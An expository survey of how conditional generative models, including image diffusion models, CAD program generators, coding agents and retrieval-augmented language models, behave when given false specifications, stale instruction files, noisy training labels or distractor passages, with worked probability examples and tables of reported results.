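# How generative models respond to incorrect specifications in their conditioning

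## What counts as a wrong specification

A conditional generative model is a program that produces an image, a text or a piece of code to match a specification. The specification may be a class label, a sentence, a list of features or a file of instructions. Developers train the model on pairs of an example and a specification that is true of it, such as a photograph and its caption. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each example more probable given its specification. A user then supplies a new specification s, and the model samples an output x from its learned estimate of p(x | s), the probability of x given s. If the user also supplies a partial input b, such as half a program or a blurred photograph, the model samples from an estimate of p(x | s, b).

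This procedure does not check whether s is true. The training pairs were mostly consistent, so the model has learned what usually goes with a given word, and in use it receives only the word. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (Xiao, 2026) describes the comfortable assumption that a false word at worst gives no benefit and leaves the output as it would have been without it. Testing this assumption takes some care, because several situations can be mistaken for a wrong specification, and several comparisons for a test of the assumption.

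### A plate described as tall

The running example is adapted from Xiao's experiment with design descriptions. In computer-aided design, a short program can describe a mechanical part by drawing a flat outline and extruding it, which means pushing it upwards to a given depth to make a solid. Xiao calls a part thin if the depth is less than 0.3 times the outline's largest width, and tall if the depth is more than twice that width.

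Suppose an engineer is writing a program for a cover plate. She has specified an outline 100 mm wide but not yet the depth, which she intends to be 10 mm. The part would be thin at a depth under 30 mm, tall at a depth over 200 mm, and neither in between. She gives the unfinished program to a model to complete, but the attached description is "tall" when it should be "thin".

The plate she has in mind is the target. The description is a wrong specification because it is false of this plate, even though it is well formed, uses a word the model has learned, and would be correct for some other part. The outline is consistent with both options, so the depth the model writes will depend on the description and on the model's prior, which is what it would tend to produce from the outline alone.

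### Three situations that look similar

A prompt can mention something that should not appear in the result. If the engineer asks for "a cover plate with no holes" and gets a plate with a hole, her prompt was true and complete, but the model added a hole because the prompt mentioned holes. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this over-realisation in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, their work on image generators.

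A counterfactual prompt deliberately asks for something that contradicts ordinary facts, such as a coin as tall as a candle. The request isn't false, because it doesn't describe any particular existing coin. A model that produces a flat coin has therefore failed, even though its prior favours one because almost every coin in the training data is flat. This is the reverse of the cover plate example.

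Finally, the error can be in the training data. If someone had labelled thousands of plates "tall" before training, the model might have learned that "tall" means flat, and a correct specification could then produce the wrong part. This label noise changes the meaning the model learns for a word, whereas the engineer's bad description misuses a word the model learned correctly. Xiao uses an extreme form of label noise as an experimental control, pairing every training program with another program's description.

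Producing a tall object when the input contains "tall" is a failure for the plate but a success for the coin, so the match between input and output is, on its own, little evidence of whether the model succeeded.

### When the same words are a request

Now suppose the engineer has changed her mind and types "tall" herself because she wants a post on the same footprint instead of a plate. The outline, the word and the resulting part are the same as before, but nothing has gone wrong. "Wrong" has a definite meaning only when the specification estimates something that already exists, whether a finished object, a photographed scene, the current state of some code, or an intention that somebody has already formed. Xiao makes this point about his own experiment, in which a script read each description off a finished program, so every description could be checked as true or false of some program.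 If users had typed the descriptions as editing instructions, a mismatch would often have been a legitimate request for a change. Using a script makes it possible to identify wrong descriptions, but this artificial set-up also limits how far the results generalize.

Following an instruction that conflicts with existing code can count as a failure or a success, depending on which of the two is considered wrong. Two studies of coding agents illustrate this. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running a project's code. Most coding agents begin by loading an instruction file that developers keep in the project. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another. One file had the line "Use print() for progress messages"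 while the code used a logging library. Two agents followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices, which Xu and Wu consider the problem to be fixed. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also gave agents a written rule that contradicted all the relevant existing code. One such rule was to send task identifiers as strings, although every existing handler sent numbers. The agents obeyed the rule and produced working code in 59 of 60 trials, which Zhu and colleagues consider a success.

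The agents did much the same thing in both studies, although the experimenters had made the sentence a leftover in one and a new decision in the other. Xu and Wu explain why the two are hard to tell apart from the wording alone. A line such as the one about print() is phrased as a command, but it describes the code as it was when someone wrote the line. When the code changes, the description becomes false but its wording stays the same. They suggest separating real rules ("Run the tests before you commit") from descriptions that an agent could check against the code ("We use print for progress messages").

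That seems right, but it doesn't fully justify their own test cases. They built each conflict into the project and stipulated that the file was the outdated side, so an agent that read the line as a plan to move the project to print() was arguably reading it fairly. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer kind of case. The instruction file of pyflow, a code-analysis framework, includes a test command that points to a particular folder. The maintainers moved those tests in July 2026, but the line remained through two later edits of the file. The line is false regardless of what anyone intended, because the folder no longer exists.

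### Where wrong specifications come from

Outdated documents are the source of wrong specifications with the best counts. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker over the instruction files of 356 public code repositories. In 23.0% of the repositories, it flagged at least one reference to code that no longer existed. The typical affected repository had a single flagged reference, and only 230 of the 18,048 references checked were stale. One of the two researchers inspected 50 of the flags by hand and judged 18 of them false alarms or ambiguous. The checker also misses any reference that developers added after a file's first version. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as a sign that such errors are detectable rather than as a precise rate, which is probably right.

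Even a brief error can matter because agents load these files at the start of every session. Xu and Wu describe a file at Supabase, a database platform, whose instructions for agents specified version 18 of a software library for 13 days after the project had moved to version 19.

A retrieval error instead supplies a genuine description of the wrong object. For example, a search system looks for the cover plate's record and returns the record of a post, which is current and correctly formatted. Xiao constructs his wrong descriptions the same way, by taking the true description of a different program. He points out that such an error passes every check of format and vocabulary that the correct description would pass.

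A specification can also be another model's prediction. Image upscalers, which turn a small or blurred photograph into a sharp one, often take a list of tags from a separate recognition model run on the same photograph. *SRSR* (Chen, Abdolshah and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which the tagger wrongly produced the tag "camouflage", and the upscaler painted camouflage-like patterns over an area that should have been stones. The target here is a real scene that a camera recorded, but the picture looked plausible, and only someone with the original could see the error. Chen and colleagues argue that wrong tags can damage the result more than having no tags at all, and that the tagger goes wrong mainly on badly degraded photographs. Those photographs presumably also give the upscaler the least other information, so the errors would tend to occur where they can do the most harm.

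### Ignoring, following, breaking down

A model given the description "tall" for a thin part can respond in three ways. It can ignore the description and complete the part as it would without one. It can follow the description and write a depth over 200 mm. Or it can fail, producing a program that doesn't run or a shape that matches neither the target nor the description. An agent that writes a report can also mention the conflict, whichever of the three it does. In Xu and Wu's study, Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and still mostly followed the file.

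Telling these responses apart takes several conditions, and the table gives invented figures for 100 parts in each.

| What the model receives | Intended part | Comes out thin | Comes out tall | Neither, or does not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct specification ("thin") | thin | 80 | 3 | 17 |
| Wrong specification ("tall") | thin | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Masked condition (description left out) | thin | 30 | 4 | 66 |
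| Unconditioned baseline (separate model) | thin | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| Correct specification ("tall") | tall | 4 | 85 | 11 |

Adherence is the share of the target's features that the output has or, when only one feature is at stake, the share of parts that come out as intended. Suppose adherence is 80 with the correct description and 40 with the wrong one. A researcher who ran only those two conditions would know that the correct description is better, but not whether the wrong one does harm or only fails to help. An unconditioned baseline, which is a separate model trained without any descriptions, can distinguish the two. If its adherence is 60, the wrong description does harm, because it produces lower adherence than having no description.

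Adherence can't distinguish a model that follows the wrong description from one that breaks down. If the wrong description had produced 40 thin parts, 5 tall ones and 55 failures, adherence would still be 40, but the false word would have ruined the output rather than steered it. A result of 60, equal to the baseline, would suggest that the model ignored the wrong description only if the correct description had changed the result, because a model that never learned to read descriptions would score 60 with any description.

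Leaving the description out of an existing model's input (the masked condition) is not equivalent to training a second model without descriptions (the unconditioned baseline). If all of a model's training examples had descriptions, the absence of one may itself impair its performance. Xiao ran both versions and found that wrong descriptions did worse than the unconditioned baseline but somewhat better than the masked condition, so the choice of comparison determines whether wrong descriptions appear to hurt or help. This problem is smaller if developers train the model to accept incomplete specifications. *Use What You Know* (2026) describes a model whose specification is a chart of which variables influence which, with "unknown" as a permitted entry. Its performance dropped quickly as more of the stated relations pointed the wrong way, but only gradually as more of them became "unknown".

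Removing the instruction file from a project is a fair stand-in for giving a large general-purpose model no specification, because projects without such files are common inputs. Nobody is going to train a second version of the model that has never seen an instruction file. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) compared a written standard that agreed with good existing code, no standard, and a standard that prescribed a worse practice. According to Mehtiyev and colleagues' account of the results, agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions with the good standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with the bad standard, so the bad standard was worse than none.

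A false line can also lead to about as many tool calls as no line at all, which fits the assumption that a false specification is no worse than a missing one. Mehtiyev and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run with the outdated test command from pyflow than with the corrected command. Deleting the line led to about as many calls as the outdated command did, because the agent then had to work out for itself how to run the tests.

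### Three meanings of "more often"

In the invented figures for the cover plate, whether falsely naming a feature makes it appear more often depends on the comparison.

Tall parts appear more often when the description names the feature than when it doesn't (35 against 3). This difference, called uptake, is the direct evidence that a false word has steered the output. Measuring uptake requires a sensible baseline for "not named", because some features appear regardless. Huang and colleagues replace the word with a blank and count how often the thing still appears, since a picture of an airport tends to contain a plane even when the description doesn't mention one. Xiao compares wrong descriptions that name a feature with wrong descriptions that don't, and counts only parts whose true design lacks it.

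Tall parts appear less often than thin ones, which are the target's true feature (35 against 40). Uptake can be large even when the correct feature appears more often, because the partial input and the prior both make that feature more likely. This comparison matters more than uptake to someone deciding whether to use the output at all.

Tall parts appear less often when "tall" is wrong than when it is correct (35 against 85). This difference doesn't establish that the model has partly detected the error, because the two groups contain different parts. An outline drawn for a post is likely to be narrower than one drawn for a plate, and it may lead to a large depth with very little help from the description.

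## What probability theory and training on wrong labels predict

Most outlines 100 mm wide belong to flat parts, so the engineer's unfinished program is evidence that the missing depth is small, while the description "tall" is evidence that it is large. An ideal model, meaning one that has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly, combines the two by Bayes' rule. Its response to a false description therefore depends only on how common the feature is and how often the training descriptions were right.

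### Weighing the description against the prior

Let q be the prior probability of a feature, such as "tall", given the partial input. Suppose that a training description was right about the feature with probability r, whether or not the part had it. "Tall" could then accompany a program for two reasons. Either the part was tall and the description was right, which has probability rq, or the part was not tall and the description was wrong, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − q). Among all the programs described as tall, the share that really were tall is

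P(feature | named) = rq / (rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)).

If r = 0.99 and one in ten parts with this outline is tall, then q is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.099/0.108, or about 0.92. The ideal model then writes a tall part in 92% of its samples. If only one in a thousand such parts is tall, it does so in about 9%. The probability is one half when q equals 1 − r, so when 1% of descriptions are wrong, the model writes a tall part in most samples only if more than 1% of parts with that outline are tall.

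The calculation is shorter in odds, the probability that the feature is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Naming the feature multiplies its odds by r/(1 − r), which is 99 here.

If the training descriptions are always right, r is 1 and the formula gives 1 for any q above zero. The model then writes a tall part for every outline that permits one, however unusual that would be. Training discourages hedging, because any probability the model gives to outputs that contradict a true description makes the training example less probable. Xiao's script produced training data of this kind because it read the descriptions off finished programs.

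The r in the formula describes the training data, but the descriptions the model receives in use may be less accurate. Suppose the engineer's search system returns the wrong record one time in twenty. With q = 0.1, the correct probability of a tall part is then about 0.68. A model trained on perfect descriptions still gives 1, because its training data contained no information about the error rate of a search system added later.

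At the other extreme, the descriptions may be independent of the examples. "Tall" then accompanies tall parts and other parts equally often, the formula gives q, and naming the feature changes nothing. Xiao's derangement control, which attaches every training description to the wrong program, approximates this. The effect of naming the feature depends on how much more often the word accompanies tall parts than other parts, which raw accuracy doesn't show. If 1% of parts are tall and someone shuffles the descriptions at random, a description still agrees with its part about tallness 98% of the time, because most parts aren't tall and most descriptions don't say "tall".

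The formula doesn't depend on whether a particular description is true. A false "tall" on the cover plate and a true "tall" on a post with the same outline lead to the same distribution of depths. Correct learning from reliable descriptions therefore produces high uptake, so high uptake isn't evidence of a defect in the model. Even in theory, a false word can be worse than no description. With q = 0.1, the ideal model avoids a tall part 90% of the time when it has no description, but only about 8% of the time when it is given a false "tall" and r = 0.99.

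### Inputs that training never contained

Suppose that the program already contains a depth of 10 mm, so the part can't be tall, and that every training description was true. Then r = 1 and q = 0, and the formula gives 0/0. Probability theory gives no answer for this case, and training never scored the model on it because "tall" never accompanied such a program. Much the same holds for combinations that are possible but so rare that the training set contains none.

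The model's output then depends on how its network generalizes from its training inputs. It might follow the description, ignore it, or produce incoherent text, and only an experiment can show which.

In *Conditioning Diffusion Models via Attributes and Semantic Masks for Face Generation*, Giambi and Lisanti (2023) used a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Their model can draw a face from a mask that marks which pixels belong to the nose, the hair and so on. They swapped components between the masks of two faces turned in different directions and gave the model the incoherent result. The generated faces closely matched the mixed masks, but the model partly corrected the components that no longer fitted. It therefore followed some of the incorrect specification and ignored some of it, although the evidence is a few pictures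 with no measurement.

Giambi and Lisanti also looked through 5,000 faces generated from genuine masks and found only a few unrealistic ones. Some came from masks that were rare in the training set, and others from an unlucky combination of mask and starting noise. These faces still matched their masks. They conclude that the model matches the condition at the expense of image quality, which makes its failures "faithful but unrealistic". The masks in this test were correct, so the test is only indirect evidence about wrong ones. But a rare correct mask and a wrong one pose a similar problem for the network, since it has had little training on either.

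Small errors seem harmless by comparison. When Giambi and Lisanti replaced the dataset's own masks with imperfect ones from a face-parsing program, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) went from 8.31 to 8.20. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images using features from a recognition network, and lower is better. The difference is too small to mean much, and FID doesn't measure whether each face matches the person in the original photograph.

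### Why the model's likelihood does not expose the error

A developer could detect a wrong label from the model's probabilities if, for example, a photograph of a cat were far less probable under "truck" than ordinary photographs are under their own labels.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). They used flow models, which can compute the exact probability of an image. For each test image, they compared the log-likelihood under the correct class with that under the most probable wrong class. The gap was much smaller than the ordinary variation in log-likelihood between images, so the mislabelled images didn't stand out.

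This happens because a label carries little information. Naming one of C equally common classes gives at most log C, which for ten classes is 2.3 in natural logarithms. If the image's log-likelihood is about 14 higher under the right class than under each of the others, the model assigns the right class a probability of 99.999%. (The paper's figure of about 6 for this gap is in base-10 logarithms.) The log-likelihood of a whole image runs into the thousands, and most of it concerns colours, edges and textures that have little to do with the class.

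The same models could still tell the classes apart. Their best versions classified 99.3% of the digits and 84.0% of the photographs correctly by computing each image's likelihood under all ten labels and choosing the label with the highest. Comparing labels for the same image can therefore reveal a mismatch that a fixed threshold on the likelihood misses. Fetaya and colleagues chose the hardest wrong label for each image, so a label picked at random would leave a larger gap, though probably still a small one compared with a variation of thousands.

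The likelihood is even less useful in generation. If the engineer's model writes a post because the description included "tall", the post is probable given "tall", so a high likelihood confirms only that the model followed the description.

This arithmetic also qualifies the prediction for r = 1. An ideal model follows perfect descriptions completely, but training on true labels does not guarantee that a real model makes full use of them. A model that ignores a class label loses at most log C per image, and it can improve its score far more by getting the textures right. The basic CIFAR-10 model of Fetaya and colleagues classified only 56.8% of the photographs correctly, and the versions that classified more accurately had slightly worse likelihoods.

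### Wrong labels in the training data

For label noise, Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, start from an identity:

p(x | noisy label i) = Σⱼ P(true class j | noisy label i) · p(x | true class j).

For each noisy label, a model learns a mixture of the true classes' distributions, weighted by each class's share of the examples with that label. This assumes that every example in a class is equally likely to get a particular wrong label, which is a simplification because annotators presumably make more mistakes on unclear pictures.

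Suppose a dataset has ten classes of equal size and 40% of the labels in each class are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine classes. Of the images labelled "cat", 60% are then cats and about 4.4% come from each of the other classes. An ideal model trained on these labels and given "cat" therefore draws a cat 60% of the time. The other 40% of its samples are good pictures of other classes, such as dogs and trucks. Because the model learns a mixture of the classes, each sample shows a single class rather than a blend, such as a cat with truck-like features.

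The weights come from the same Bayes calculation as before, and wrong labels affect rare classes most. If cats make up 1% of the images and the other nine classes 11% each, the same error rate leaves only 12% of the "cat" images correct.

In a diffusion model, a misleading label has most of its effect in the early steps. At each step the network estimates the score, which is the direction in which to change the noisy picture to make it more probable. Na and colleagues prove that the score for a noisy label is a weighted average of the scores for the true classes. The weight of each class is its probability given both the label and the half-finished picture. This is the trust formula again, with the half-finished picture as the partial input. Early on, the picture is almost pure noise, so the weights depend almost entirely on the label. Towards the end, the class is clear from the picture,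 and the label hardly matters.

The mixture identity also predicts that a model trained on shuffled labels should produce images that look fine overall but match their labels less often, because shuffling moves images between classes without changing the collection as a whole. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (Chen, Dobbie and colleagues, 2025) reports results consistent with this. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, an ordinary diffusion model's overall FID rose only slightly, from 1.92 to 2.07. Its class-wise FID, which compares the images generated for each label with real images of that class, rose from 10.23 to 30.45.

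The prediction holds less well as label noise increases. Overall FID rose to 3.67 with 60% of the labels wrong and to 5.84 with 80%. An ideal learner's FID would have stayed constant, so very unreliable labels apparently also make it harder for the network to learn what images look like.

### Recovering the true classes

The mixture identity suggests that training can undo the mixture if the developer knows the mixing weights. Researchers first tried this with generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, and Na and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models as TDSM. Ordinary training compares the network's output for the given label with the target. TDSM computes the network's output for every class, averages these outputs with the weights described above, and compares the average with the target. The noisy labels then constrain only the average, so the separate outputs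 can match the true classes.

TDSM estimates the weights with an additional classifier, which predicts the noisy label from the half-finished picture, and a table of how often each class receives each wrong label. Na and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true classes if the table is correct and invertible, and that using the same weights for all pictures and noise levels would not work.

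This approach is fragile when many labels are wrong. With ten equal classes and a share e of labels wrong at random, the difference between the predictions for two labels shrinks by the factor 1 − 10e/9. The factor is 0.56 at 40%, 0.11 at 80%, and zero at 90%, where the labels contain no information. Undoing the mixture magnifies the remaining difference and the estimation errors with it, by about ninefold at 80%.

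Chen, Dobbie and colleagues therefore try to correct the labels. Each training image starts with a blank label. A small network attached to the diffusion model is trained on the noisy labels to predict a label from the model's internal features. A running average of its predictions becomes the image's new "pseudo condition". The method relies on neural networks' known tendency to fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so the label updates have to stop early.

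A second component adds random noise to the pseudo conditions during training. It leaves the label intact when the image is pure noise and scrambles it when the image is nearly clean. This is consistent with the result of Na and colleagues, because the label matters most when the image contains the least information.

The table gives class-wise FID for evenly spread errors (lower is better). CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes.

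| Dataset | Labels wrong | Ordinary model | TDSM | Pseudo conditions with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 10.23 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 16.21 | 12.16 | 10.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 30.45 | 15.92 | 10.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 51.69 | 41.56 | 33.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 79.42 | 78.98 | 68.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 66.97 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 79.91 | 78.71 | 71.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 100.04 | 93.24 | 76.56 |
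| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 117.75 | – | 104.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 146.97 | – | 133.09 |

TDSM removes most of the damage on CIFAR-10 at 40% label noise and almost none at 80%, much as expected from the shrinking factor. The table has no TDSM values for CIFAR-100 at 60% and above because TDSM training often collapsed there. The newer method comes close to the clean result on CIFAR-10 up to 40%, but at 80% it also leaves most of the damage.

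Some of the claims for the newer method are too strong. Chen, Dobbie and colleagues write that it beats TDSM by more than 10% on all class-wise measures, but on CIFAR-100 with 20% of labels wrong, it improves class-wise FID by about 9%. Pseudo conditions alone gave a worse score than no correction (37.09 against 30.45 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong), so the added noise is essential. On a class-wise measure of how much of the real images' variety the generated images cover, the method scored 93.84 with 20% of labels wrong, while the ordinary model trained on clean labels scored 81.57. Repairing labels can't explain a better score than correct labels gave, so part of the gain must come from something else.

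The kind of error also matters. In a second test, mislabelled images were given only the labels of similar classes, such as cats labelled as dogs. With 40% of labels wrong, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model had a class-wise FID of 15.18, about half its value under evenly spread errors. On CIFAR-100 at 40%, the newer method gave no improvement (89.34 against 89.13), while TDSM reached 73.13. A plausible reason is that a network needs fine details to separate similar classes, and by the time it has learned those details it may already be memorising the wrong labels.

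### Guidance amplifies true and false specifications alike

Most image generators don't sample directly from their estimate of p(x | s). They use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the specification. During training, the developer drops the label from some examples at random, so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. At each sampling step the program then combines the two predictions:

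guided score = γ · ∇ log p(x | s) + (1 − γ) · ∇ log p(x).

The score is ∇ log p. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling, while a larger γ pushes the prediction past the conditional one, away from the unconditional one.

The usual idealisation treats the result as a sample from p(x | s)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a feature has prior probability 0.1, naming it raises this to 0.5, and γ is 2. The feature gets weight 0.5²/0.1 = 2.5 and its absence gets 0.5²/0.9 ≈ 0.28. After rescaling, the feature appears with probability 0.9.

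The description raised the odds of the feature from 1/9 to 1, a factor of 9, which corresponds to training descriptions that were right 90% of the time. Guidance with γ = 2 applies this factor twice, which gives the same result as training on descriptions that were right 98.8% of the time. Guidance therefore overrides what the model learned from its training data about how often descriptions are wrong. In the earlier case with r = 0.99 and q = 0.001, guidance with γ = 2 would raise the ideal model's rate of writing a tall part from 9% to 91%.

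The calculation is the same for a false specification. If the part in the first example should not have the feature, guidance reduces the share of correct outputs from 50% to 10%.

Guidance counteracts label noise. In the example with ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the ideal model drew a cat 60% of the time when given the label "cat". If the classes don't overlap, γ = 2 raises this to about 95%, because guidance favours images that the label makes more common. Guidance that compensates for wrong labels in training therefore also makes a wrong specification at generation time more harmful.

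### How real samplers depart from the ideal

An actual image generator need not reproduce the 0.9 in the example. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proves by counterexample that neither of two standard sampling procedures, DDPM and DDIM, produces the idealised distribution. A sampler would need the scores of the idealised distribution with noise added. Guidance instead adds noise to two distributions separately and then combines their scores, which generally gives a different result.

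In the first example, all the distributions are bell curves with the same centre and differ only in spread. With γ = 2, the idealised variance is 0.67, while DDPM gives 0.58 and DDIM gives 0.50. With γ = 5, the idealised variance is 0.33, while DDPM gives 0.22 and DDIM gives 0.06. Both samplers concentrate the samples more than the formula implies, and the choice of sampler makes a large difference at high γ. In a second example, which has two well-separated clusters, both samplers also shift the centre of the samples.

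Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the exact distribution for deterministic samplers such as DDIM. It is the idealised distribution multiplied by

exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) · D),

where D adds up the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional scores along the path from noise to picture, weighted by the noise schedule. For γ above 1, pictures become less likely if their path went through regions where the two predictions disagreed strongly. The strength of the amplification thus depends on the whole path, and nobody can read it off the prior, the conditional probability and γ alone. In a toy model with known scores, samples closely matched this formula.

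The departures occur in discrete data as well as continuous images. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds them at every positive guidance strength in models that fill in masked symbols.

Guidance can also change how pronounced a feature is. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved a case in which the images for one condition form several clusters and the unconditional model's distribution is a single broad cloud. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre of the cloud by γ and pulls the samples towards the one image that the model would produce from zero noise. They found both effects in large pretrained image models. This suggests that guidance would exaggerate a wrongly specified feature and make it vary less between samples, so drawing several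 samples would be less likely to reveal the error.

These are tendencies across many samples. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) reports simulations with 10,000 runs at each guidance strength, in which guidance improved the match to the intended class on average but not for every image. None of this work tested false specifications, but the sampler performs the same computation for a false label as for a true one, so the results should carry over if the model has learned the label.

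Some image generators write a picture as a sequence of symbols, one at a time, as a language model writes text. Guidance changes their logits, the raw scores for each possible next symbol, by adding a multiple of the difference between the conditional and unconditional logits. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, point out that explanations of guidance based on removing noise don't apply to these models. In three such models, always choosing the highest-scoring symbol without guidance produced almost uniformly coloured images, because both sets of logits favoured repeating the previous symbol. The difference between the two sets contained most of the texture.

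Turning guidance down therefore limits the effect of a doubtful specification, but it can substantially reduce sample quality. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 has an FID (lower is better) of 9.62 without guidance and 2.27 with a guidance scale of 1.5.

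## Language and code models given false text

In Xiao's experiment, the design description was a fixed field that the model had learned to rely on in training, and a wrong description made it perform worse than an unconditioned baseline. Most false text reaches a language model less formally, such as when a search system adds a false passage to a question, a programmer leaves an outdated comment in the code, or a colleague sends a mistaken bug report. General-purpose models are trained on text of widely varying reliability, so an ideal model would weight a passage according to how reliable similar text was in training.

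A model can score lower with false text than without it for several reasons. It may follow the text and also label it true if asked. It may follow the text even though it would label it false. Or the extra material may only distract it, in which case irrelevant text should lower the score by a similar amount. These can all produce the same accuracy, so telling them apart requires further test conditions.

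### Passages that overwrite a correct answer

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, attached short passages to questions from NQ-open, a set of factual questions with short answers. A "restated" passage repeats the correct answer in other words. A "distractor" passage leaves it out and contains something of the same type, such as a nearby year. Asked when the US normalised relations with China, the model correctly answered January 1, 1979 without a passage, but answered 1978 when given a passage that mentioned a major announcement in that year.

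Tao and Agrawal call this neutral regression, meaning that the model replaces a correct answer although the passage gives it no good reason to. They count both kinds of passage as neutral, which is a slightly odd name for a distractor, since it pulls the model towards a particular wrong answer. The passage about China is merely misleading, but another distractor gives the wrong date for the Articles of Confederation, which it describes as ratified and in operation in 1780 instead of on March 1, 1781.

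Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 60.4% of the distractor questions correctly without a passage and 36.2% with one. Xiao cites this drop as a precedent for his own result. Both scores count exact matches with the reference answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. Tao and Agrawal also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The last two columns of the table show results for decoding methods explained below.

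| Model | Scoring | No passage | Distractor | Distractor, CAD | Distractor, NWCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | exact match | 60.4 | 36.2 | 11.4 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | model judge | 40.8 | 51.3 | 32.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | exact match | 44.0 | 36.4 | 26.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | model judge | 58.4 | 57.8 | 29.8 | 62.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | exact match | 36.2 | 34.2 | 19.8 | 40.0 |
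| Ministral-3-8B | model judge | 41.4 | 52.8 | 41.0 | 55.8 |

Measured by exact match, the distractor lowers accuracy in all three models, by 24 points in one and 2 in another. Measured by the judge, it raises accuracy by more than 10 points in the two smaller models and makes almost no difference in the largest. Tao and Agrawal write that the judge leaves their overall conclusion intact. That is true of their decoder's ranking, but not of the fall below the no-passage baseline. A judge of meaning should also accept nearly every exact match, yet it gives Llama-3.1-8B 40.8% without a passage, where exact matching gives 60.4%. The two sets of scores may cover different questions. Until this discrepancy is explained, the fall in exact-match accuracy from 60.4% to 36.2% is weak evidence that a distractor is worse than no passage.

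The evidence better supports the narrower claim that neutral passages can make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. For each kind of neutral passage, Tao and Agrawal also selected 300 questions that the model answered correctly and confidently without a passage, so any error with a passage replaced a correct answer. All three open models made such errors, as did GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, especially with distractors. But this test can't show whether passages also correct errors, because it excludes the questions that the model got wrong without a passage.

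It's also unclear whether the models believed the distractors. Prompts with a passage included an instruction to answer "using only the references above", so a model that answers 1978 may simply be following that instruction.

### Falling back on the answer without the passage

Context-aware decoding (CAD) is an older method for making a model pay more attention to a passage. It runs the model with and without the passage and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of logits:

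CAD logits = (1 + α) · logits with passage − α · logits without passage.

This is the same formula as classifier-free guidance with γ = 1 + α. As theory predicts for a misleading specification, accuracy on distractor questions is lower with CAD than with ordinary decoding in every row of the table.

The method of Tao and Agrawal, NWCAD, also runs the model twice, but it usually picks one of the two runs instead of mixing them. For each new token (a word or piece of a word), it goes through these steps:

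1. It measures how far the passage has changed the probabilities of the next token, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. It also measures how decisive each run is by the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely tokens.
2. If the divergence is at most 0.3 and the run without the passage has a gap of at least 0.30, it uses that run's logits unchanged.
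3. Otherwise, if the run with the passage has a gap of at least 0.05, it uses those logits.
4. If neither condition holds, it uses a variant of CAD. This happens for only 1–2% of tokens.

Both runs then continue from the token chosen.

Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 70% and a wrong one 30% without the passage, and the passage reverses these figures. The divergence is about 0.08 (in natural logarithms), so the decoder keeps the right token. If the passage instead moves the right token from 95% to 5%, the divergence is about 0.49, and the decoder follows the passage. The name "no-worse" is therefore accurate only for tokens that pass the test in step 2, and a false passage that completely changes the model's prediction can still produce a wrong token.

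In the main results, NWCAD more than recovers the loss for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 66.0% with the method and 60.4% without a passage. But on a sample of 100 distractor questions elsewhere in the paper, the same model scored 50% without a passage, 29% with one, and 31% with NWCAD. The tuning tests also give about 30% at the same thresholds. Scores of 66% and about 30% can't both be right for comparable questions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

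Protecting correct answers against distractors can reduce accuracy on helpful passages, which contain the answer to a question that the model gets wrong on its own. With only the first check, the decoder preserved 87.6% of correct answers against distractors and got 83.3% of the helpful cases right. Raising the divergence threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 preserved 94.4% of the correct answers, but accuracy on helpful cases fell to 45.5%. The full version got 97.1% of helpful cases right at the lower threshold, so the loss seems small at that setting. However, Tao and Agrawal chose the thresholds on the same questions, which inflates these figures. They then used the same thresholds for the other two models.

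No threshold can determine whether the decoder should follow a passage. The same evaluation includes NQ-SWAP, a set of questions whose passages contain a substituted answer. Giving the substituted answer counts as correct there, whereas following the passage counts as an error on the distractor questions.

### One bad passage among twenty

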